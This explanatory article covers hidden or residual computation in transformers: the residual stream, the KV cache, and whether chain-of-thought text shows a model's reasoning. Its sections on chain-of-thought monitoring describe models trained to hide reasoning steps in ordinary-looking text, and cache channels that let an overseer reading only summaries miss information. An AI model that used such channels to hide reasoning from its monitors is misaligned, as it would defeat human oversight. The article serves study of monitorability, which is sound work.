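# Hidden reasoning or residual computation: what a transformer's chain of thought leaves out

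## What does a transformer compute that its text does not show?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that runs billions of arithmetic operations to choose each piece but outputs only the piece. Researchers disagree about how to describe the computation that the text doesn't show. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) call some of it "invisible reasoning", meaning consequential computation inside the network that leaves no interpretable trace in the output. Wang (2026) goes further in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treating the internal process as the main site of reasoning and the written steps as a partial view of it. Wang also considers, but rejects as a default, the view that extra computation of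 any kind explains most of the gains credited to reasoning. "Residual computation" is a more cautious term for computation that affects the output and that a reader cannot recover from the text.

### One question through the network

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and instructed them to reply immediately with only the number. DeepSeek V3 got 21% of the questions right, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 got 27%. These scores are low, but lucky guesses cannot account for them because the sums can fall anywhere from 3 to 199. In the example, tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6, so the answer is 80. When a model replies "80", its text contains neither 74 nor 6, the intermediate values needed to solve the problem by addition.

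DeepSeek V3 is a convenient example because its maker published its dimensions. DeepSeek (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model uses 37 billion of them to process each token. The parameters are arranged in 61 layers, which run one after another.

Before the first layer, a program called a tokenizer cuts the question into tokens. These are short strings of characters, often whole words, from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, here an ordered list of 7,168 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. If x₀ is the original vector and f₁, f₂ and so on are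 what the layers add, the stream after layer 30 is

x₃₀ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f₃₀.

Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The stream itself does no processing. "Hidden states" is a general term for the vectors a model computes at each layer and position, and researchers most often examine those in the residual stream.

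The word "residual" has three meanings here. In "residual stream" it comes from residual networks, an earlier design in which each layer computes a change to its input instead of a replacement for it. In "residual computation" it means the computation that a reader cannot recover from the text. These two are not the same, because much of what passes through the residual stream ends up in the text, and some of the residual computation takes place in other parts of the layers. Brauer and colleagues also use the word in a statistical sense, for a score minus its average over many examples.

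Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on every position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so with three vectors that the model computes from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

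output at position t = Σ weight(t, j) × value(j), for j = 1 to t.

DeepSeek V3 runs 128 of these comparisons in parallel in every layer. A separate attention head performs each one with its own queries, keys and values, so one head can put most of its weight on "tungsten" while another puts most of its weight on "carbon".

In a tidy account of the example, attention at "tungsten" would bring in the earlier words "atomic number of", and the feed-forward parts would add something that represents 74 to the stream. The same would happen at "carbon" for 6. At the last position, where the answer is produced, attention would collect both values and the upper layers would turn them into 80.

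The evidence fits parts of this account. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into the tokens it would predict if the network stopped there. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum decoded most strongly at the answer position, and the two atomic numbers decoded more weakly. When it answered incorrectly, the atomic numbers were still present to some extent, but the sum was missing. This suggests that the model recalled the numbers but failed to add them. It does not establish that the model uses 74 and 6 as a person would, since later layers don't always rely on the values that a researcher can decode.

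After layer 61, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by another large table, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The run from the lookup table to the scores is called one forward pass, and it yields one token.

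To generate each new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier positions. The software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them twice. DeepSeek V3 saves space by storing 512 numbers from which it can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that carry information about position. That makes 576 numbers per layer, or about 35,000 per token across all 61 layers. Later positions therefore draw on far more than a list of words. But *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens, which matters for whether the text determines what the model does next.

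### Upwards, forwards, and back only as a token

Because of the order of these operations, information moves up through the layers and forwards along the text. Layer 30 gets its input from the stream as layer 29 left it, at the same position and at earlier ones. Whatever layer 30 adds can therefore reach layers 31 to 61, at its own position or any later one. It cannot reach layer 29 at a later position, because layer 29 there works only from what layer 28 and the layers below it have produced.

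Information from a transformer's later layers can return to its earlier layers only through the output. Once the model has chosen a token, the software appends it to the text, and the token enters the next forward pass at the bottom, through the lookup table. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens at some point. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, similarly explain that a longer input makes the computation wider, but only a generated token fed back into the model makes it deeper.

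Suppose the question had asked for the element whose atomic number is that sum (mercury), and that the value 80 first forms in layer 50, a number invented for this example. If the model has to name the element without writing the sum, it has only layers 51 to 61 to get from 80 to mercury. Later positions do not help, because the 80 is available there only above layer 50 too. If the model writes "80" first, the number enters at the first layer, and the model can use all 61 layers to get to mercury. How tightly this limits unwritten work depends on how much a single layer can do at once, which can be a good deal.

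The written number also leaves out information that the vector in layer 50 may have held, such as a close second candidate, say 81, or some trace of where the 80 came from. None of that enters the first layer with the token, but it remains available to the upper layers of later positions through the cache.

### How much fits in a token, and how much in a vector

A residual-stream vector in DeepSeek V3 has about 6,750 times as many bits as a token. The model's vocabulary has 129,280 entries, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), so a token conveys at most log₂ 129,280, or about 16.98 bits. The vector has 7,168 numbers, which come to 114,688 bits at 16 bits each, the precision at which Brauer and colleagues saved them. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller model, with about 15 bits for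 a token and 40,960 for a vector, a ratio of roughly 2,700.

Such ratios measure the capacity for information, not how much of that capacity is used, so it is a mistake to treat them as a measure of unseen thinking, as people sometimes do.

The hidden states at the first token of a prompt depend only on that token, because the model has no earlier tokens to attend to. At any layer, the vector there can take at most 129,280 different values, one for each possible token, so it carries at most 17 bits, although it has room for 115,000. Each further token in the prompt adds at most another 17 bits, so a vector at the end of a twenty-token question carries no more than about 340 bits about that question. A prompt would need about 6,750 tokens before there were as many possible prompts as possible values of a single vector.

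The layers change the form of information. The word "tungsten" implies the atomic number 74 to anyone with a periodic table, and the network's parameters contain something like that table. Turning "tungsten" into 74 adds no information in the bit-counting sense, but it puts the information in a form that the next step can use. An argument about hidden reasoning has to be about this kind of conversion, which a count of bits does little to measure.

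The extra room may still be in use. Elhage and colleagues found that the token vectors occupy a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for the layers to store results in, and they expected demand for that space to be high. The 17 bits for a token are also a maximum, reached only when all tokens are equally likely. After "The capital of France is", the next token gives a reader almost no new information.

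The comparison by Zhu and colleagues also involves two designs. An ordinary transformer never feeds its final vector back into the first layer. Some experimental systems, called latent-CoT models, do feed a vector back in place of a word, and the large figure describes this link between their reasoning steps. In DeepSeek V3, the link is a 17-bit token, plus whatever later positions read from the cache as they pass through the layers.

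### Written reasoning and what it reports

A model that is allowed to write before it answers might write "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6. 74 + 6 = 80." This intermediate text is its chain of thought (CoT). Each number in it re-enters the network at the first layer, so the model can look up and write down one number at a time, then add the two from the text.

At first, users got a chain of thought by asking for it, with worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models are trained to produce one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Korbak and colleagues note that the training typically rewards the final result and does not grade the written steps directly, so the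 steps change only insofar as they help to reach that result. Training therefore pushes the chain to be useful much more than it pushes it to be a good explanation. Korbak and colleagues think that models mostly use the chain the way people use language, because they learned from human text, but warn that some relevant reasoning may never appear in it.

Levy and colleagues offer the analogy of a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The board will fill up with whatever the person needs in the next interval, but it will not record every calculation in between, and it may contain private abbreviations. Levy and colleagues therefore distinguish reasoning tokens, the symbols as the network uses them, from reasoning text, the same symbols as an English speaker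 understands them.

Faithfulness, unlike plausibility, is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. The three short sentences about tungsten are plausible to anyone who checks them against a periodic table, but they are faithful only if the model used 74 and 6 to reach 80. The model could instead have had 80 in its hidden states before it wrote the first word, in which case the sentences would be correct but would have played no part in producing the answer. A faithful chain of thought doesn't have to be complete. No readable text could list billions of operations, so every chain of thought leaves out most of the computation. The omissions matter when a reader would need the missing information to understand the answer.

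### Three uses of "hidden chain of thought"

"Hidden reasoning" often means text that a company can read but does not show to its customers. OpenAI decided not to show users the raw chains of thought of o1. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the company's reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chains. Willison, who disliked the decision, took "competitive advantage" to mean keeping other companies from training on the text. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they receive from its Claude models is a summary, never the raw chain, and that many of the models return no such text by default.

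The phrase can also refer to text that means something other than what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues give a harmless example with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number is computed from the earlier ones. A program could add ten to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. It would still compute the sequence correctly, but a reader would see the wrong numbers. A model using this scheme on the tungsten question would write 84 and 16 before answering 80. Researchers have trained language models to conceal reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text. Baherwani and colleagues review that work but treat it as separate from their own subject, because a reader with the key could still recover the information from the text.

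The remaining sense is computation that the model never writes in any form, and the dispute over hidden reasoning is about this sense. When DeepSeek V3 replies only "80", neither an employee with access to the raw output nor a codebreaker can extract 74 and 6 from it, since 50 and 30 also add up to 80. A reader who knows some chemistry can work out from the question what the model should have looked up, but can't tell from the reply whether the model looked it up and then added. Brauer and colleagues call this "hidden computation" in some places and "hidden reasoning" in others, although calling it reasoning is a much stronger claim.

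## Does the written text fix what the model does next?

In an ordinary transformer, the tokens so far and the model's parameters determine every calculation in the next forward pass. Levy and colleagues base their account of chains of thought, State over Tokens, on this fact. A program's state is whatever it must keep to carry on from where it stopped. A transformer that has written "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6." can carry on from the question and those words alone, so they are its state. If software deletes part of the text but keeps numbers that the model computed from it, the remaining text and the parameters no longer determine the next pass.

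### The text as state

Levy and colleagues treat the model as a function M that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more token. The starting sequence S₀ is the user's input. If Sₖ is the sequence after k new tokens, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means attaching the new token to the end. The function M stays the same from one step to the next, because the parameters don't change while the model is answering. Only the sequence grows. If a person typed the first half of a chain of thought by hand, or copied it from another model, M would continue it exactly as if it had produced those tokens itself.

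A function always gives the same output for the same input, but most software picks tokens partly at random. Levy and colleagues therefore count the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, as part of the input. Without the seed, the text fixes the probabilities of the next token but not which token the software picks.

The state is also the whole token sequence, including the developer's instructions and the raw chain of thought, which a user may not see. A user who receives only a summary of that chain does not have the state.

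### Rebuilding the cache

Later positions constantly read from the KV cache, none of which appears on the screen. The software could delete the cache and rebuild it from the tokens, so it is not a separate memory.

To rebuild the cache, the model starts again from the token vectors. Layer 1 computes its keys and values from these vectors and outputs new vectors, from which layer 2 computes its own keys and values, and so on up to the last layer. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens cannot alter its entries. The rebuilt cache therefore matches the one the model filled in gradually the first time.

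In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six small models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with a cache, then 30 again without one, rerunning the entire text for every token. The two outputs were identical for all six models. Generating without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

Rounding can make cached and uncached outputs differ. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on three other models, which wrote up to 128 tokens on school mathematics problems. With 16-bit numbers, the two outputs differed somewhere in every case. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c), and the two methods add in different orders. When they switched to more precise 32-bit numbers, the outputs agreed. Qasim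 and colleagues may have seen no difference because their outputs were much shorter.

Rounding can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. The effect is not entirely neutral, since the models scored higher with the cache in eight of nine comparisons. But the 32-bit result indicates that the whole effect comes from the order of the arithmetic. Apart from rounding errors, the cache holds no information about the problem that a rerun would not reproduce.

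### What the text determines without describing

A text can determine the cache without showing what is in it. When the software rebuilds the cache for the tungsten question, it re-creates all the hidden states, including any that represent 74 and 6. Inspecting those states requires rerunning the text with the model's parameters and the right tools.

The text fixes the next computation, but that computation cannot be identified from the resulting token alone. A model could reach "80" by adding 74 and 6 or by some shortcut, and the state would be the same from then on. Levy and colleagues describe state as forward-looking because it contains what the process needs to continue but need not record how the process got there.

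They trace the habit of reading a chain of thought as an explanation to two misconceptions. One is that the text is complete. In their example of the Catalan numbers, a program computes 42 by multiplying the earlier numbers in pairs and adding the results:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

The program writes down 42 but none of the five products. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that computes two numbers at each step but writes only the second. Its record would read 1, 5, 42, and it would recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them. Each program can reach the right answer using its own record, but neither record contains the method.

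The model and the reader may attach different meanings to the same words, and assuming otherwise is the other misconception. The version of the Catalan program that adds ten to everything it writes shows how the meanings could differ. Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might be code for something other than reconsidering.

These examples show that a program can be designed to behave this way, but they are not evidence that language models do. Levy and colleagues leave open whether learning from human text inclines models to use words in their ordinary senses. They do assert that chains of thought are not faithful explanations, but they base this claim on their review of other people's experiments, and it does not follow from the update rule.

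### Deleting the text and keeping the cache

Rebuilding the cache requires all the earlier tokens. The cache entries for token 1,000 depend on the 999 tokens before it. If software deletes the first 900 tokens but keeps the entries for token 1,000, nobody can reconstruct those entries from the remaining text.

Developers have a practical reason to remove finished reasoning from the cache, which grows with every token and takes up expensive memory when chains of thought are long. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize their reasoning as they go. The model writes a block of reasoning, which averages about 1,150 tokens in the training data, followed by a summary of about 194 tokens. The software then removes the block from the cache. The model can still attend to the question, the summaries and the block it is currently writing, but not to the finished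 blocks. The summary's keys and values stay in the cache, and the model computed them while it could still attend to the full block.

To test whether that matters, Kontonis and colleagues ran a version of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in two modes. In the normal mode, the software kept each summary's original cache entries. In the restart mode, it discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the question and the summaries alone. This changed the stored numbers but not the wording of the summaries. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, was 66.1% in the normal mode and 50.8% with restarts.

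The drop of 15 points is probably not noise, even though the test had only 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each in the normal mode and eight with restarts. For a comparison on one such set, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ABRIDGEKV*, put the margin of error at roughly five percentage points either way. This is only a rough guide, because they used a different model and equal numbers of attempts.

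A more serious difficulty is that the restart gave the model a kind of summary entry that was absent from the final stage of its training. That stage hid finished blocks, but the model had computed its summary entries while those blocks were still visible. Some of the loss could come from this mismatch with training rather than from missing information. Kontonis and colleagues did not train a second model on restarted caches to separate the two.

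They also looked for specific information in the cache. They planted a random five-digit code in the second block of a chain of thought and ran the model over the text with finished blocks hidden. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal numbers, to identify each digit from the cache entries of the summaries. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

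| Summary | Could the model attend to the block with the code? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, the code came later | about 10% | about 10% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the software had removed it | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The code could have reached the third summary only through the cache entries of the second. The results by layer are consistent with that route. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's score on the third summary was 10.8% at the fourth layer and 26.5% at the last. Information moves up at least one layer each time it passes to a new position, so the lowest layers have little chance to receive it through an intermediate position.

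A little information about the code does leak through. If the probe's errors on the five digits were independent, its 26.7% accuracy per digit would recover the whole code about once in 740 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 by guessing. The code was unrelated to the mathematics, so the probe measures what information gets through, not what the model uses. The restart experiment suggests that the model uses something in the cache but doesn't identify what.

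### A cache that replaces the summary

Cai and colleagues do without the written summary. Their system, AbridgeKV, lets a model write a block of 512 tokens and then feeds it a series of pause tokens, which are extra inputs that produce no output. The pause tokens are the same after every block, so the tokens themselves carry no information about the text. But the model attends to the block while processing them, and their cache entries can store what it extracts. The software then frees the block's own cache entries. On average, each layer keeps 128 entries for every 512 tokens of text.

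A 4-billion-parameter model with this compressed cache got 43.0% of 446 competition problems right. A model with the same training data and a full cache got 43.8%, which is within the margin of error. So a quarter of the cache, with no summary in words, was enough to sustain solutions that averaged about 13,000 tokens.

Cai and colleagues followed a single fact through the cache by inserting a sentence into the model's own solutions that defined a random value, such as "Q₇ = 7391". One, two, four or eight blocks later, they prompted the model to repeat the value. It produced all four digits in 73% of 372 cases, compared with 98% for the full-cache model, and the rate did not fall with distance. When the researchers removed the pause-token entries for the block that contained the value, recall fell to zero, so the value must have travelled through those entries. The model attended to the right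 entries as strongly when it failed as when it succeeded, which suggests that the entries held too little information, rather than that the model failed to find them.

Numbers that arose naturally in the solutions gave a similar result. When the model reused a number from the previous block, it gave the number's later digits a probability of 0.99 with the entries intact, and about 0.69 when the researchers removed those entries or replaced them with another block's. The probability presumably stayed as high as 0.69 because the surrounding text makes many numbers easy to predict.

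AbridgeKV is stronger evidence than MEMENTO that the cache can carry usable content, but weaker evidence about ordinary models. It trains the pause tokens and the network together to make later text easier to predict, which directly rewards storing useful information in the pause tokens' cache entries.

### Models without special training

Kontonis and colleagues argue that the channel comes from the transformer's architecture, not from training. In a tiny four-layer model, the amount of leaked information stayed about constant while accuracy on the task rose from 77% to 95%. But they trained this model with hidden blocks too, so a model trained without them would be a better test.

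In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three open models short histories in which facts change, without altering the models' parameters. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update makes Stanton the creator. The software then hides the old record that Mignola created the character, and the question is who employed the original creator. The words "Dark Horse Comics" remain in view without the record that connects them to Abe Sapien.

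| Model | Original later entries kept | Later entries rebuilt without the hidden record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% |

These are scores on 600 questions about the past. As a check, Zhou and colleagues removed the hidden entries and shifted the remaining ones to new positions without recomputing them. The scores changed by at most about one point, so the loss came from rebuilding the entries, not from moving them.

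Rebuilding improved the models' accuracy on questions about the present, raising Qwen3-4B's score from 86.3% to 93.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 84.2% to 95.7%. The old entries carried information about the earlier state of affairs, which helped with questions about that state but interfered with questions about the present. This gain makes it harder to attribute the whole MEMENTO result to unfamiliar inputs, though looking up a changed fact is much simpler than competition mathematics.

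How well information survives varies widely between models. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested five models, none trained for the purpose, with a cache that held only the latest 512 positions. Each prompt contained a secret code followed by filler text, and they compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. Just after the code's own entries became unreachable, accuracy was 32% and 47% for two small Qwen2.5 models, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. When the models instead recomputed the last 512 tokens from the raw text, they did no better than chance.

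In a second version with a longer introduction to the code, the researchers also tested recall eight positions further on. Both Qwen models were near chance there and Llama dropped to 56%, but Mistral still scored 89% and Glimmer 96%. Mistral and Glimmer were designed with layers that attend only to recent tokens, so they may have learned during training to pass information along. DeLise and Cromelin caution that the five models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

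### The summary and the full transcript

Whether these caches count as hidden depends on which text a reader has. Call the question Q, the deleted blocks B, the remaining text R and the cache C. The model computed C from all three. Given Q, B and R, only one cache is possible, apart from rounding. Given only Q and R, many different blocks could have led to the same summaries, and each would have left a different cache. If H stands for the uncertainty that remains about the cache, then

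H(C | Q, B, R) = 0, but H(C | Q, R) > 0.

To rebuild the cache from the full transcript, the software has to hide each block at the same point as it did during generation. Kontonis and colleagues do this in training, where the model processes a whole sequence at once under a mask that stops later tokens from attending to hidden blocks. Cai and colleagues use the same method and confirmed that its results closely match those of token-by-token generation.

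A hidden channel is any route by which earlier computation affects later output without appearing in the text. MEMENTO has a hidden channel relative to the summaries, because the third summary omits the planted code but the cache entries there contain traces of it. It has none relative to the full transcript, which includes the code in ordinary digits in the second block and determines everything the model did with it. An overseer who reads only the summaries could therefore miss something that affects the answer. This is easy to fix, because a block can be deleted from the cache to free processor memory and still be kept in the log.

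The same distinction matters when someone wants a model to forget. *KVEraser* (2026), which presents a method for erasing passages from a cache, acknowledges that the entries the method reuses still reflect the erased passage. *Memory as a cache* (2026) likewise notes that hiding entries does not leave a model in the same state as if it had never read them.

These results do not show that the full transcript describes what the cache contains. The model wrote down the five-digit code, the value of Q₇ and the secret codes before the software removed them, so those experiments test whether the cache can carry written information after the text is deleted, not whether it also carries results that the model never wrote. The Abe Sapien question comes closer to testing this, but the accuracy scores are compatible with two possibilities. The later entries might preserve only the link between Mignola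 and the character, or they might contain the combined fact that Abe Sapien's creator worked for Dark Horse Comics, which appears nowhere in the text.

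## What do the two descriptions claim?

Both descriptions depend on a distinction between what is in the text and what is not, which is hard to draw. The full text and the parameters determine the hidden states, apart from rounding, so "residual" cannot mean extra information in the ordinary sense of information theory.

### Nothing extra, by Shannon's measure

Call the text T, the hidden states H and the answer Y, and write U for uncertainty in bits. Claude Shannon's conditional mutual information, I(H; Y | T), is the number of bits that the hidden states reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the text. It comes out the same in either direction, so it also equals what the answer reveals about the hidden states:

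I(H; Y | T) = U(H | T) − U(H | T, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0.

Both terms are zero because anyone who knows the text and the parameters has no uncertainty about the hidden states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a related limit, that a hidden state carries no more information than the transcript about any truth that the conversation settles.

A chain of thought can carry information beyond the prompt. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures this as I(Z; O | X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain and O the output. This quantity can be well above zero, since one prompt can lead to many chains.

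The zero for hidden states holds only for a reader who knows the parameters. For anyone else, the hidden states can reveal something about the parameters. Even a person with a copy of DeepSeek V3 on disk doesn't know its 671 billion parameters in any useful sense. They would have to run the model to find out what it does with "tungsten", and Shannon's measure doesn't count that computation.

### What a limited reader can extract

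Cryptographers have long faced the same problem. An encrypted message is as informative as the original to someone with unlimited computing power, who can break the code, but it looks like noise to everyone else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure of information that accounts for limits on the reader's computing power.

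They start with V, the set of prediction methods open to a particular reader. It might contain all linear classifiers, or everything a chemist can do in a minute with a pencil. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the average surprise under the best of these methods:

U_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) over all methods f in V.

Usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers that uncertainty:

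I_V(X → Y) = U_V(Y) − U_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this measure is the same as Shannon's. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, although it cannot create Shannon information. Examples include decrypting a message and converting "tungsten" to its atomic number, 74.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to what a network's internal representation adds to a baseline that the reader already has. With the text as the baseline, the formula becomes

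I_V(H → Y | T) = U_V(Y | T) − U_V(Y | T, H).

Suppose a reader with no periodic table wants to predict whether the model's reply to the tungsten question will be odd or even. Given only the text, the two are equally likely, so the reader's uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe on the hidden states that predicts the parity with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time, lowers the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The hidden states therefore give this reader 0.53 bits of information beyond the text. But if the reader can also run the model, and the software always picks the most probable token, the text is enough to predict the reply and the hidden states add no information.

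To estimate this quantity, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the hidden state, then subtract the first score from the second. They used this method to measure how much each layer of ELMo, an early language model, revealed about a word's part of speech. The usual method, which scores the hidden state alone and subtracts the baseline's score, gave 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent drop between layers was in information that the word itself already supplied.

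As a first definition, computation is residual for a given reader when the hidden states give that reader usable information that the text does not. The definition is incomplete until we specify the reader and what they are trying to predict. A chemist can get 74 from the word "tungsten", so the atomic number isn't residual for a chemist. DeepSeek V3's reply may still be residual for the chemist, because the model gets most such sums wrong and knowing chemistry doesn't help much in guessing a wrong answer.

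Denamganaï's results show that the usefulness of a transcript or a hidden state depends heavily on what is being predicted. A language model acting as judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from closely matched false ones. With the transcript, it closed 92% to 100% of the gap between its score on shuffled evidence and a perfect score. With only an English description of a hidden state, written by a model trained for that job, it closed 12% of the gap for one monitored model and about 25% for another. The transcript was therefore by far the better source for facts about the conversation. But the transcript does not establish whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which Denamganaï determined by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's causal effect from the hidden states, although the English descriptions never mentioned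 the hint.

### Changing the states while keeping the text

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The other workable definition avoids this problem by intervening: hold the text fixed, change the hidden states, and see whether the answer changes. In the notation of causal inference, the hidden states have an effect if, for some replacement h′,

P(Y | T, do(H = h′)) ≠ P(Y | T),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the states instead of observing them. This is compatible with a mutual information of zero. In normal running the hidden states never vary while the text stays the same, so no amount of watching could reveal their separate effect. The experimenter has to break the link between the two.

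*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) sets out a general scheme for such tests. It separates the token history from the "work state", which includes the hidden states and the cache, and calls a system sensitive to a change at some stage if the change alters the average error rate. Boman reports no experiments, but Cai and colleagues made such a change by removing the cache entries for one block, and recall of a planted number fell to zero.

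Boman warns that sensitivity to one stage doesn't make that stage the sole cause. Filling a middle layer with random numbers will change almost any answer, which shows only that the layer is connected to the output. A more informative experiment would copy in the states from a question about iron (atomic number 26) and carbon, and check whether the answer changes from 80 to 32.

Each definition covers one part of the term "residual computation". One requires that the computation affect the output, and the other requires that a reader be unable to recover it from the text. A clear case meets both requirements.

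### Six claims of increasing strength

"Hidden reasoning" is a claim about what the hidden states are doing, which neither definition specifies. Researchers have no agreed scale for such claims, so the ordering below is new.

| Step | Claim | In the tungsten example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect | Unwritten states affect the answer. | Changing the hidden states changes the reply. |
| 2. Content | The states carry content about this question. | They differ between tungsten and iron in a way that matters for the reply. |
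| 3. Intermediate values | The states hold the partial results that a solution needs. | They contain 74 and 6. |
| 4. Dependence | The model computes later values from earlier ones. | It gets 80 from that 74 and that 6. |
| 5. Generality | The procedure works on new and longer cases. | It works for unfamiliar pairs of elements, and for three elements. |
| 6. Concealment | The model keeps the content out of the text in order to conceal it. | It omits 74 and 6 so that nobody will see them. |

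Residual computation needs only step 1. Hidden reasoning needs roughly steps 3 to 5, and deliberate hiding needs step 6.

Evidence that a model's hidden states affect its answer is easily mistaken for evidence that they carry content about the question. Baherwani and colleagues found what looks like an effect without such content. They placed meaningless tokens between a multiplication question and its answer, and in one setting accuracy rose even though the model could not attend from those tokens to anything before them. The states at those positions therefore cannot have been working on that particular question.

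A state can also carry information about the question without containing an intermediate value. A state that represents "chemistry" or "expect a two-digit number" may well improve the answer, but it contains neither 74 nor 6.

Showing that one number in a model depends on others is harder than showing that the right numbers are present. A model might hold 74, 6 and 80 because it recalled each one separately, not because it computed 80 from the other two. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses the term "instance-adaptive" for written reasoning in which the work at a later token depends on a result found at an earlier one. The paper's main puzzle, deciding whether any three entries in a list add up to zero modulo 10, doesn't require this. A model that writes a row of dots before answering could add a different pair at each dot, all at the same time. But within each dot,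 one layer could add the pair and the next could look for the third entry, so the later layer would depend on the earlier one even if no dot depended on the dots before it.

Unlike a store of answers, a procedure generalizes to new cases. The 118 known elements make about 6,900 pairs, so a large model could in principle memorize every sum, though its training text is unlikely to have listed them.

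Concealment implies a purpose, so it differs from unwritten computation in kind, not just in degree. A model could conceal a crude association that involves no intermediate values, and it could take several unwritten steps without concealing anything. DeepSeek V3, for example, replied with only a number because it was instructed to.

### What researchers call it

Baherwani and colleagues use the strong word "reasoning" for a weak claim. Their definition of "invisible reasoning" requires little more than step 1, so the term is very nearly a synonym for residual computation, but a reader who sees only the phrase will take it to mean much more. They test for it with three criteria: meaningless tokens improve performance, the improvement depends on which tokens are used, and different models benefit from different tokens. They accept that these criteria establish a causal effect but leave the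 model's algorithm unknown. They don't attribute the gains to extra computation alone, because extra tokens also change positions and attention patterns. They also don't claim that such tokens would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

Pfau and colleagues chose "hidden computation" for their subtitle, which suits the evidence better, although they too write of "reasoning" across the dots. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "implicit reasoning" for reasoning that occurs without intermediate text. According to the survey, nobody had yet given a dedicated account of how such reasoning unfolds inside the models.

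*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, responds to confusion over terms. It reports that some safety researchers use "neuralese" for long chains of vectors fed back into a network, while others use it for an alien language written in tokens. The post classifies hidden reasoning mainly by where it takes place: in such loops, in parallel within the hidden states, or in coded text. This helps people avoid misunderstanding each other, but an example can belong to the "parallel" class whether its evidence reaches step 1 or step 5.

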